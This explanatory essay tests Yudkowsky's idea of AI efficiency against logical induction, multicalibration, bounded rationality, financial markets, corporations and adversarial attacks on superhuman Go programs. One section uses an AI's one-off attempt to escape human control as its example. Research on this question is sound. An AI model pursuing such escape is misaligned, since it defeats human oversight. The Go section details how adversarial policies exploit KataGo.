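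A logical inductor learns patterns long before anyone can prove the individual cases. If a program generates true statements that are easy to write down but very slow to prove, the inductor eventually gives each one a probability near 1 as it appears. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of 10%.

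It also passes a version of the residual test. An observer chooses which questions to count, using any efficient rule that may depend continuously on past and current prices. The average residual on those questions goes to zero, provided that the answer to each one is known before the next is priced. Without this feedback, the theorem guarantees only that the average keeps returning close to zero. Suppose, for example, that the digits of π settle questions in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with the same answer throughout each batch. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should say 50% every time, even though its average residual will then swing back and forth forever and be far from zero after a large batch of true answers.

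### How long the limit can take

The construction gives a rough limit on how much a trader can gain before the guarantee takes effect. The firm gains less than $1, and the other copies can lose at most $2 between them, so no copy's weighted profit can exceed $3. Trader number k with budget b can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 10 with a budget of $10, this is about $3.1 million. If every mistake is worth 15 cents to the trader, as the residual in the flagged questions would be, the proof allows about 21 million mistakes. The real number might be far smaller, but the proof doesn't show this.

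A better proof could not remove the problem entirely. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which a logical inductor's price for it will stay above, say, 99 cents. If a program could do this at every level of confidence, one could find out whether any statement was provable by waiting until the calculated day and checking the price. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability for all statements of arithmetic.

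Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found a related obstacle to computing one fixed set of probabilities for all the statements in a language that includes arithmetic. If every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, then no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities. The most natural weaker condition, which replaces truth with provability, makes them definable but still not computable. A logical inductor avoids this obstacle by revising its prices forever. A program can compute the prices for any given day, but not the values they converge to.

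### Forecasts that pass every test in a class

A finite guarantee is possible if one fixes the class of tests in advance and allows a small error. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagined a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached. The outcomes are either real or simulated by coin tosses weighted by the program's predictions. A test is any procedure that takes a file with its outcome and outputs yes or no. The program passes if, for every test in the chosen class, the frequency of yes on real outcomes differs from the frequency on simulated ones by at most ε.

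How hard the program is to build depends on what the board may examine. In the table, s is the size of the largest test, q is the number of times a test may query the program, d is the number of bits describing a patient, and c is a constant.

| Level | What the board may examine | Size of a program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Files and outcomes | About s/ε² |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for each patient in the files | About s/ε² |
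| Oracle access | Also predictions for any other patient, real or invented | About s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code access | Also the program's code | About d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

The human who flagged 200 questions after seeing the agent's 30% forecast had sample access. This level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated overall and within every group in a chosen collection. The flagged questions are one such group.

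To build a predictor that passes, one starts with any predictor, searches for a test it fails, adjusts the predictions in the direction the failure reveals, and repeats. Each adjustment brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so the process stops after about 1/ε² rounds. Each round adds one test to the predictor, so its final size is about s/ε².

At the oracle level, the tests query the predictor. If each test may make q queries, each new version of the predictor must contain q copies of the previous one, so its size grows at least q-fold every round. With ε = 0.1 and the constants set to one, a predictor at the sample level is about 100 times the size of the largest test. At the oracle level, with just two queries per test, the factor is 2^100, or about 10^30.

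Other constructions would also need heavy computation. Dwork and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem on networks, that the computation needed to pass the tests cannot stay within any fixed polynomial of the computation the tests use. Their proof uses a series of increasingly hard problems. A test checks the predictor's answer to one problem using its answers to slightly easier ones, so tests that use little computation can force the predictor to solve a problem that the tests could never solve alone. An agent that people can question is therefore potentially much harder to make efficient than one that only publishes forecasts.

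A model can also pass every test without being true. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell them apart. A predictor that says 50% for everybody will pass, although it is wrong by 0.5 about every patient. In terms of the original definition, its errors are large but nobody can foresee them.

### How many outcomes the agent needs

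According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), multicalibration with an average error of ε requires about 1/ε³ observed outcomes, compared with about 1/ε² for plain calibration. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes a million outcomes instead of ten thousand. The higher figure applies when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. With a small fixed number of groups, about 1/ε² outcomes are enough, because one can estimate the frequency separately for each combination of groups.

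*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) covers an agent that forecasts events one after another. Its total error over T forecasts must in the worst case grow like T^(2/3), so the average shrinks like 1/T^(1/3). This rate can be illustrated with an agent that knows the true probability of each of a million events and rounds it to one of 100 values. Rounding contributes a total error of roughly 1,000,000/100 = 10,000. The agent uses each value about 10,000 times, and chance shifts the number of those events that happen by roughly √10,000 = 100, which adds another 10,000 across the 100 values. Finer rounding would increase the error from chance, and coarser rounding would increase the rounding error.

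An agent scored on plain calibration can do slightly better by biasing its forecasts so that past chance errors cancel out. Sorting the forecasts into three groups is enough to prevent this: those well above the true probability, those well below it, and those close to it. Biasing a forecast then creates an error in one of the first two groups, while honest forecasting leaves the chance errors in the third. Even an agent that knows every true probability would therefore show some residual error on a finite record, so a small residual error is not evidence that a human knows better.

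Multicalibration can also measure what a human adds. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) divides cases into sets within which no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell one case from another. If a human's predictions still vary with the outcomes inside such a set, a simple formula that uses those predictions has a lower squared error than every algorithm in the class, by at least four times the square of the covariance between predictions and outcomes. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the covariance between flags and outcomes is 0.03, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.0036 per question. The actual improvement, averaged over all the questions, is 0.0056.

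When Alur and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, the algorithms were more accurate than the doctors on average. But for nearly 30% of patients, who could be identified in advance, the doctors' judgements improved the predictions. The result doesn't show whether the doctors had private information, such as from examining the patient, or read the same image better than the algorithms did. Only the second explanation would make the algorithms inefficient on the same-evidence reading. A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), adds a way to prove, for yes-or-no outcomes, that no algorithm in the class can make the human redundant.

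### Choosing actions by auction

Instrumental efficiency is harder to test because the agent carries out only one plan and nobody sees what the observer's plan would have achieved. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore proposes a criterion that uses only the rewards the agent receives.

Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The critics are programs called hypotheses, which recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward for it. The agent has to meet two conditions:

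- Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose one option always pays 0.6, and a hypothesis always recommends it and promises 0.6. The promise never fails, so the agent may estimate less than 0.6 only finitely many times. The agent also must not overestimate, so it has to earn at least 0.6 on average, from this option or another as good. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that the agent's average reward eventually at least matches any guaranteed reward that an efficient program can identify.

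An auction produces an agent of this kind. Every hypothesis has an account and can't bid more than its balance. In each round the highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays the reward it promised in its bid and collects the reward that follows. A hypothesis that starts with 2 units, promises 0.8 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.3 each time it wins. After five wins it has 0.5 left, and a rival that promises and delivers 0.6 can outbid it. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance each round, so even a bankrupt one gets more chances.

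Oesterheld and colleagues give another example, in which an option only appears to be better. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation, and nothing otherwise. When the agent takes A, an onlooker can correctly say that B was worth 1. But an agent that chose B for that reason would receive nothing, so the onlooker has not identified a better strategy. An agent that satisfies the criterion learns to take A almost every time.

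The auction can be as slow as logical induction. In the paper's example of an allowance, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. If hypothesis 100 has excellent advice but a rival reliably bids 0.6, hypothesis 100 would need to save up more than 0.6 before it could win, which would take a number of rounds with over 2,600 digits. An allowance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n would reduce this to about nine million rounds, but it would let the agent overestimate its rewards for longer.

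### An agent with more computation than its critics

Each of these constructions makes the agent efficient relative to a limited class of critics by running those critics, or something equivalent to them, inside the agent. The agent therefore needs more computation than any single critic. For bounded inductive rationality, the extra computation can be small. If each hypothesis may use about t² steps in round t, an agent can meet the criterion with about t² steps multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes.

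The agent itself needs more than t² steps, however. If t² steps were enough, some hypothesis could also calculate what the agent was about to do, always recommend a different option, and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent tests a hypothesis only by doing what it recommends, so it could never test this one and would keep rejecting it without evidence.

This result applies to classes that contain every program within a time limit. Human civilisation is not such a class, because people use only a tiny fraction of all possible methods, and many of those are poor. A pocket calculator has far less computing power than a brain, but it is efficient relative to any unaided person at multiplying large numbers. An agent might therefore become efficient relative to civilisation without doing more computation than civilisation does. But civilisation's tools could include the agent itself, and people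 who ran a copy of it for ten times as long might find mistakes in its plans.

The programs also vary in how practical they are. Alur and colleagues ran theirs on real medical data. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical". It is computable, but that means only that it eventually finishes calculating each day's prices.

### Plans that happen only once

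Yudkowsky's thesis matters most for plans that an agent may carry out only once, such as an attempt to escape human control, but the theorems support it least in these cases. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with nonsense, because a trader can earn only a limited amount in a finite time. An agent could therefore meet the criterion and still assign absurd probabilities on the one day that matters. Bounded inductive rationality has the same weakness, since one disastrous choice in a million rounds changes the average reward by at most a millionth. Its agent is also designed to maximise the reward of the current decision and ignore the effect on later ones, whereas the steps of a plan usually bring a reward only at the end.

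Multicalibration comes with finite guarantees, but they too hold only on average. A predictor with an error of 0.01 may be completely wrong about any kind of case that makes up less than 1% of the total, and a rare, important plan could easily be such a case.

An agent can sometimes get around this by dividing a unique plan into familiar steps. A new bridge may be unique, but engineers have poured concrete and ordered steel thousands of times, so an agent could learn unbiased estimates for each of those steps. Any small errors in the estimates compound, however. Suppose a plan has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gives each a 97% chance of success when the truth is 95%. It will estimate the plan's chance of success as 0.97^20 = 54%, when it is really 0.95^20 = 36%. Detecting an error of 0.02 in one kind of step at two standard errors takes roughly 300 outcomes,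 which is feasible for pouring concrete but not for a step no one has tried. People working against the plan may also change their behaviour once they notice it, so that earlier outcomes no longer predict later ones.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a tutorial on this family of algorithms, shows how they achieve calibration by correcting past mistakes, without any insight into what will happen next. They can produce an excellent record over thousands of forecasts and still be no help with the first question of a new kind.

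None of this proves that an agent would be inefficient on a unique plan. Its human critics also lack feedback, so they have to rely on an argument that the plan is flawed. Yudkowsky originally reasoned that a sufficiently capable agent could follow the same argument and correct the plan. But the agent also has to recognise that the argument is better than the many bad ones it could consider. In the mathematical results, bad traders and bad hypotheses lose influence because they lose money over repeated outcomes. On a plan that happens once, the agent has to judge the arguments before it sees any outcome, and these theorems don't show that it can do so correctly.

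## How far do markets and companies support the idea?

Stock markets are the main real-world precedent for epistemic efficiency. Traders' judgement is tested against real prices every day, and those who judge badly lose money and influence, as they do in logical induction.

### How trading uses up knowledge

Suppose a share sells for $10 and an analyst discovers that it is worth $14. Every thousand shares she buys raise the price by $1, so she stops after 4,000, when the price reaches $14. She paid $12 a share on average, so her discovery has earned her $8,000. A second analyst who discovers the same thing the next day earns nothing, because the price already reflects it. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, traders now compete to be first by milliseconds.

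In 1965 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out what happens when traders have used up all the available knowledge in this way. If they could tell today that tomorrow's price would be higher, they would buy today and raise the price at once. So if P₁ is today's price, P₂ is tomorrow's and I is everything traders know today, then

E[P₂ − P₁ | I] = 0.

This is the earlier condition for an efficient forecast, with tomorrow's price in place of the outcome. It allows large price movements. For example, a share in a drug company might be worth $100 if regulators approve its only drug and $20 if they reject it. If the odds are even, the share should cost $60 before the decision. The decision will move the price by $40, but nobody can predict in which direction.

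Eugene Fama's 1970 survey of the evidence made three versions of the hypothesis standard:

- **Weak form:** nobody can predict price changes from past prices.
- **Semi-strong form:** nobody can predict them from any public information.
- **Strong form:** nobody can predict them even from private information.

The strong form of the efficient market hypothesis resembles the all-evidence reading of efficiency and fails for the same reason. A director who knows about an unannounced takeover can predict that the share price will rise. The semi-strong form most closely matches the same-evidence reading.

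### What the record shows

Most specialists accept at least the weak form of market efficiency. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2009) cites a survey of nearly 650 finance professors in which only 8% generally disagreed with it for the American stock market.

Testing the hypothesis is difficult because some predictable price changes are not errors. Shares rise on average over long periods, partly because investors want a reward for taking risks. Researchers can call a predictable rise a mistake only if they first specify how large the normal reward is, so every test of market efficiency also tests a theory of normal returns. A share price is therefore not a pure estimate, unlike a count of hydrogen atoms.

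Track records can also mislead. Arbital mentions people who make steady money by selling options, a kind of insurance against price movements, until one crash wipes out their gains. Suppose a strategy has a one-in-60 chance each month of losing 60% and otherwise earns 1%. Its average return is about zero. Yet the chance of five years without a crash is (59/60)^60, or 36%, so more than a third of the people who try it will have a perfect five-year record.

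Most professional funds that pick shares do worse than their index over long periods. Costs alone could explain this, though people often cite it as evidence that markets are efficient. All investors together own the whole market, so their average return must equal the market's before costs and be lower after them. This would be true even if prices were full of errors, since one trader's gain from an error is another's loss. A winning streak doesn't prove skill either, because if 1,000 managers each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about one would beat it ten years in a row.

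There are exceptions, however. The hedge fund Medallion, run by Renaissance Technologies, made very large profits for decades, too consistently to be plausibly explained by luck. Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. The best-documented pattern is momentum. In 1993 Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported the results of buying the tenth of shares that had risen most over the past six months, selling the tenth that had done worst, and holding both positions for six months. The strategy had an average cumulative return of 5.1% in data from 1965 to 1989 and 3.65% from 1941 to 1965, but it lost 6.56% from 1927 to 1940.

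Maymin also cites research showing that such patterns tend to weaken substantially after publication. This supports the account of how trading on knowledge uses up its value, but it also means that there were errors to find. Prices may be efficient relative to nearly everyone but not relative to human civilisation, which includes Medallion.

### Prices when research costs money

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly. If prices did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and the information would never get into prices.

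Suppose it costs $50,000 to study a company properly, and an analyst can trade 100,000 shares before the price adjusts. The research pays only if she expects the price to be wrong by at least 50 cents a share. Smaller errors persist, but most traders can't exploit them because finding out whether the price is too high or too low would cost more than they could gain. If software cut the cost of the study to $500, the threshold would fall to half a cent.

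An agent whose thinking uses up time or other resources faces a similar choice. A courier who would need two minutes to find a route that saves one minute should not look for it. A bystander who happens to know that route could still suggest it as an improvement, so the courier is not instrumentally efficient by the strict definition, even though he was right not to look. The losses from such errors should be small compared with the effort of finding them, so they matter less when the stakes are high. But the agent must estimate the value of further thought before doing it, and could badly underestimate that value.

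The paradox itself does not apply to a single agent, which keeps the whole benefit of what it works out. In a market, other traders can learn what a researcher found by watching the price, so the researcher pays the whole cost of the research but gets only part of the benefit.

### Are some patterns too hard to find?

Maymin argues that markets miss patterns because finding them takes too much computation. The argument relies on a question in computer science, whether P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Some problems in NP are NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time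 method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

Maymin reduces each share's history to a series of rises and falls. A strategy uses the last t changes to decide whether to buy or stay out. There are 2^t possible patterns of changes and two choices for each, so with t = 5 there are 2^32, or about four billion, strategies. For a single share, an investor can avoid testing them all by looking up what followed each pattern in the past and buying after those that more often preceded a rise. With several shares and a fixed budget, buying one share leaves less money for the others, so choosing the most profitable set of purchases becomes a version of the knapsack problem, the NP-complete problem of choosing which items to pack in a bag of limited size. Maymin concludes that if P ≠ NP, the search will outgrow investors' computing power as price data accumulate, and profitable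 patterns will go unnoticed.

Maymin also argues the converse, that an efficient market could solve NP-complete problems. Each yes-or-no variable in a logical formula becomes a share, with "buy" for yes and "sell" for no. Each condition becomes a three-part order in which filling one part cancels the other two. If all the conditions can be satisfied together, an efficient market should find a way to do so by filling all the orders. But he does not explain what would stop a dealer from filling "buy A" in one order and "sell A" in another at the same price. The dealer would lose nothing, and the filled orders would imply that A is both true and false.

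The knapsack argument also has problems, because the knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers involved are enormous. A standard method solves it in roughly as many steps as the number of items times the budget. For 3,000 shares and a budget of $1 million counted in cents, this is 300 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

Many of the patterns would also be meaningless. There are more than a million possible 20-day patterns, but 40 years of trading contain only about 10,000 days, so hardly any pattern occurs twice. A strategy that bought only after the patterns that preceded a rise would have been right almost every time, even if the price changes had been decided by coin tosses. Maymin requires profits to be statistically significant, but with patterns this long, the threshold would have to be so high that almost no strategy could pass it.

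Even if the proof were sound, it would show less about efficiency than the paper's title suggests. Maymin separates the claim that prices are right from the claim that nobody can profit from their errors, and his result concerns only the first. No investor can exploit a pattern that no investor has enough computing power to find. If a market's prices were wrong only because of such patterns, the market would be efficient relative to everyone who trades in it, though not optimal.

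Maymin illustrates his theory with the momentum figures, which rose as the database of share prices grew from 125,000 entries in 1940 to 1.75 million in 1989. The figures cover only three periods, which is very little evidence, and he acknowledges that investors' computers also improved greatly during the last period.

### P versus NP in December 2026

Whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026, and most computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Basu and Sabin reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) that Scott Aaronson, another prominent theorist, had come to feel that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

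Two related questions were settled that autumn. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's November proof that some easily defined polynomials need impractically many additions and multiplications to compute. The result is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but the proof provides no technique for computation in general.

The other result bears more directly on Maymin, who treats the search for strategies as taking exponential time. The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) stated that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, always requires exponential time in the worst case. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October an OpenAI model found a method faster than exponential. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method still tries every possibility on any input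 with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the method is no use to a trader.

A proof that P = NP might be equally useless in practice. Maymin answers that computing power grows exponentially, so markets would eventually be able to run any polynomial-time method. But if the fastest method took n^100 steps, analyzing 1,000 past prices would take 10^300 steps, far more than any physical computer could ever carry out. A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the matter either, because good approximate methods might still find every pattern worth trading on.

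### Collusion and computing power

*Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (Maymin, 2026) extends the argument to companies that agree to keep prices high. Suppose two firms have agreed to charge $7 when demand is high and $4 when it is low, and neither can observe demand directly. If one charges $4, the other has to judge from noisy sales figures whether demand fell or its partner cheated. With many products and many possible states of demand, this becomes as hard as 3-SAT. If the firms can't detect cheating, they can't punish it, and the agreement collapses. Maymin combines this with his earlier result to conclude that a market can be efficient or competitive, but not both.

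The title again claims more than the paper proves. Besides P ≠ NP, the theorem assumes that no fast program can detect cheating noticeably better than a coin toss in the cases that arise. The firms could also avoid the hard problem by agreeing on a single price for all conditions, because in Maymin's model every firm can see the others' prices and would notice any departure. He accepts that simple rules such as matching the market leader may sustain collusion in simple markets, and that a detector that is right more than half the time can support partial collusion.

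Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, asks instead whether a market looks efficient to a participant with a given amount of computing power. A message that looks random to a simple machine may be intelligible to a more powerful one. For example, a machine with a small fixed memory cannot count a long run of rises to check whether an equally long run of falls follows, but a machine with enough memory can. This view is close to Yudkowsky's idea that efficiency is always relative to an observer, and it fits the evidence better than calling markets simply efficient or inefficient.

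### A good price for a bad plan

Market prices are a model of efficient belief, but there is no equivalent for planning. A price can be an efficient estimate of a company's value even when the company is run inefficiently. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 under a competent chief executive but $80 if the present one stays, and investors see a 10% chance that the board will replace him. The price should be 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $80 = $82, and it will rise by 22% if the board does replace him. Everyone may know that he is a bad manager, but nobody can profit from knowing it, because the price already reflects both his faults and the board's reluctance to act.

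An investor could try to correct the mistake by buying the company for $90 a share and dismissing him. But shareholders who expect the bid to succeed would rather keep their shares, which will then be worth $100, than sell them for $90. If enough of them hold out, the bid fails.

Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* is about such situations. It distinguishes a price that nobody can exploit from an institution that does its job well, which he calls adequate. One of his main examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he believed was far too tight. Investors could price in the policy but not change it, and the officials who could change it had little to gain personally by doing so.

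The book also shows that a price can be predictably wrong without being exploitable. Somebody who is sure that houses in a town are overpriced can decline to buy one, but he has no easy way to bet on a fall by selling houses he doesn't own, so his knowledge never lowers the price. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to call market efficiency "inexploitable prices", but that would be a poor name for epistemic efficiency, because house prices are inexploitable even though people can foresee the direction of their errors.

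Companies could use markets to choose between plans. A firm could let people trade its shares on the condition that the chief executive leaves, cancelling the trades if he stays, and run a second market on the condition that he stays. If the shares traded at $100 in the first market and $80 in the second, the board would know that investors expected the company to be worth more if he left. Arbital notes that most corporations don't do this. The prices could also mislead. If investors expect the board to dismiss him only after discovering a fraud, the shares might trade at $50 on condition that he leaves, even though dismissing him would raise the company's value.

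Such a market can only compare plans that somebody has already proposed. Arbital's test case is a nuclear plant that uses liquid fluoride thorium fuel. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market that would design the plant so well that anyone claiming to have a better design would almost certainly be wrong.

### Are corporations already superintelligences?

Arbital argues that corporations are not efficient, in reply to people who say that corporations are already superintelligences and as serious a threat as intelligent machines would be. Nobody can confidently dismiss a claim that a company could achieve 10% more of its goals by acting differently, under any reasonable definition of those goals. A company's share price often rises as soon as it corrects a mistake that many investors had recognised for years, such as keeping the wrong chief executive.

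A rise in the share price is not conclusive on its own, because the announcement might also reveal good news to investors. Whether keeping a bad chief executive is a mistake also depends on whose goals count, since it may hurt the shareholders but serve the chief executive very well. But this doesn't save the claim about corporations, because a group whose members have conflicting goals is hard to describe as one efficient agent.

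Arbital also argues that if companies were efficient at pursuing whatever they were paid to pursue, a customer with a well-designed contract could buy the best nuclear plant any human could imagine. No economic theory predicts this. The argument depends on a well-designed contract because an efficient company would maximise its payment, and might do so by exploiting a loophole instead of building a good plant.

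A commenter on the same page defends the analogy, accepting that corporations are not efficient but arguing that efficiency is the wrong test. The commenter thinks people reason better about AI when they imagine an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human. Organisations also have their own version of the alignment problem, and many solutions for AI might work for them too. A large manufacturer can build an airliner, which no individual could do, so it is superhuman in that domain even if its own engineers can list its mistakes.

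These positions are compatible. Corporations show that something can be more capable than any person while making errors that people can see, and Yudkowsky's reply shows only that they don't meet his stricter standard. Another reader wonders why competition hasn't forced companies to meet it. A likely reason is that a company only has to do better than its rivals, which is much easier than leaving no room for improvement. A firm that wastes 10% of its budget can prosper if its competitors waste 12%.

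Markets therefore support only part of Yudkowsky's thesis. They show that a system can produce estimates whose errors almost nobody can predict, at least on questions where people trade constantly and soon learn the results. But this works because anyone who finds an error can make money by trading on it, and the trade corrects the price, so an outsider is competing with the best human judgement already in the market. People trying to outwit an AI agent would give it no such help. The agent would also have to choose good plans, which neither markets nor corporations do efficiently.

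## What do superhuman game programs show?

Board games are a good place to test instrumental efficiency because a program chooses every move, its goal is to win, and anyone who thinks another move was better can play it out. The best programs are also far stronger than people. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post on LessWrong, the chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3700, over 800 points above the human record. On the Elo scale, a gap of that size corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1. An agent that is efficient relative to people makes no errors that they can find. People have found errors in the play of superhuman programs in both Go and chess, so being much better than people does not by itself make an agent efficient relative to them.

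### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search then tries sequences of moves. Programmers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

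Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, with three changes to the usual method:

- It learned only from its own moves, because it had no reason to imitate KataGo.
- When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running KataGo on any position, but not seeing the numbers inside the network.
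- It began with a random network, which would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength. It therefore played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and finally versions with more search.

The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. KataGo's rules gave no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, even stones with no hope of surviving. The adversary scattered such stones over KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, then passed too, which ended the game. One move before losing by 86 points, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 134. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

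Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost every game, so they trained a second one against the protected program. This training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own, and the new adversary found a weakness unrelated to passing. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, which is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

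The adversary is a poor Go player. It ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, and a novice on the team also beat it. KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the adversary, so Go players can't always be ranked in a single order of strength.

### How the encirclement works

The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, gaining enough of the board to win.

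In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the doomed group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. The expert thought someone who had played for a few months might find the necessary moves, but KataGo played elsewhere and lost.

KataGo also fails the test of epistemic efficiency in these games. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Someone who knew the trick could have said all along that the estimate was far too high. KataGo won only 2.7% of the 1,000 games, so the average gap between outcome and forecast was about 0.027 − 0.99 = −0.96. This is much larger in size than the gap of 0.15 that the human found on the 200 flagged questions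 in the earlier example.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, another LessWrong post. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network may learn to pass running totals from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the network can count the same liberties again as the totals travel round, so a ring with six liberties might look safe, as if it had twelve. Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. In many of the positions he checked, breaking the ring removed the error, even when the rest of the fight stayed the same.

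He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so KataGo had hardly any examples to learn from. This rarity also explains how KataGo could be so strong despite such an elementary flaw. A human adviser might get one chance to point out the flaw in 1,000 ordinary games, but an opponent who aims for a ring can produce one in almost every game.

More search helps a game program, but does not correct all its mistakes. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing move with a million visits of search, and reran the search with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

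Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which was the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server and was run by people unconnected with the team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the encirclement against several more leading programs.

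### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the flaw.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions with a ring on the board. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against one 2023 version. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved network, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 search visits.

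For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. If the flaw came from passing information between neighbouring points, this program might not have had it.

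New adversaries beat all three. The table gives their results, including one from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the project.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
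| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and plays as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. According to Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board*, changing the rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions, probably because the rule almost never matters.

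The vision transformer's failure counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on the type of network. The part about missing examples fits the results better. Fights around a ring vary in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it, the number of liberties on each side and much else. Wu points out that these combine into an enormous number of cases. Programs learn the cases they practise but still misjudge new ones, while people find all of them about equally easy.

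With the defences in place, the attacks took more computation and were harder for people to carry out. The newly trained adversary, for example, reached its 4% win rate at 4,096 visits after about 1,400 days of computation on a single graphics processor. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows Pelrine beating the December 2023 network when it used a single visit per move, and warns that beating it with more search takes a precision that people find difficult to learn. But anyone who can see that KataGo should save its ring can name a better move, even if they could not have brought about the mistake themselves.

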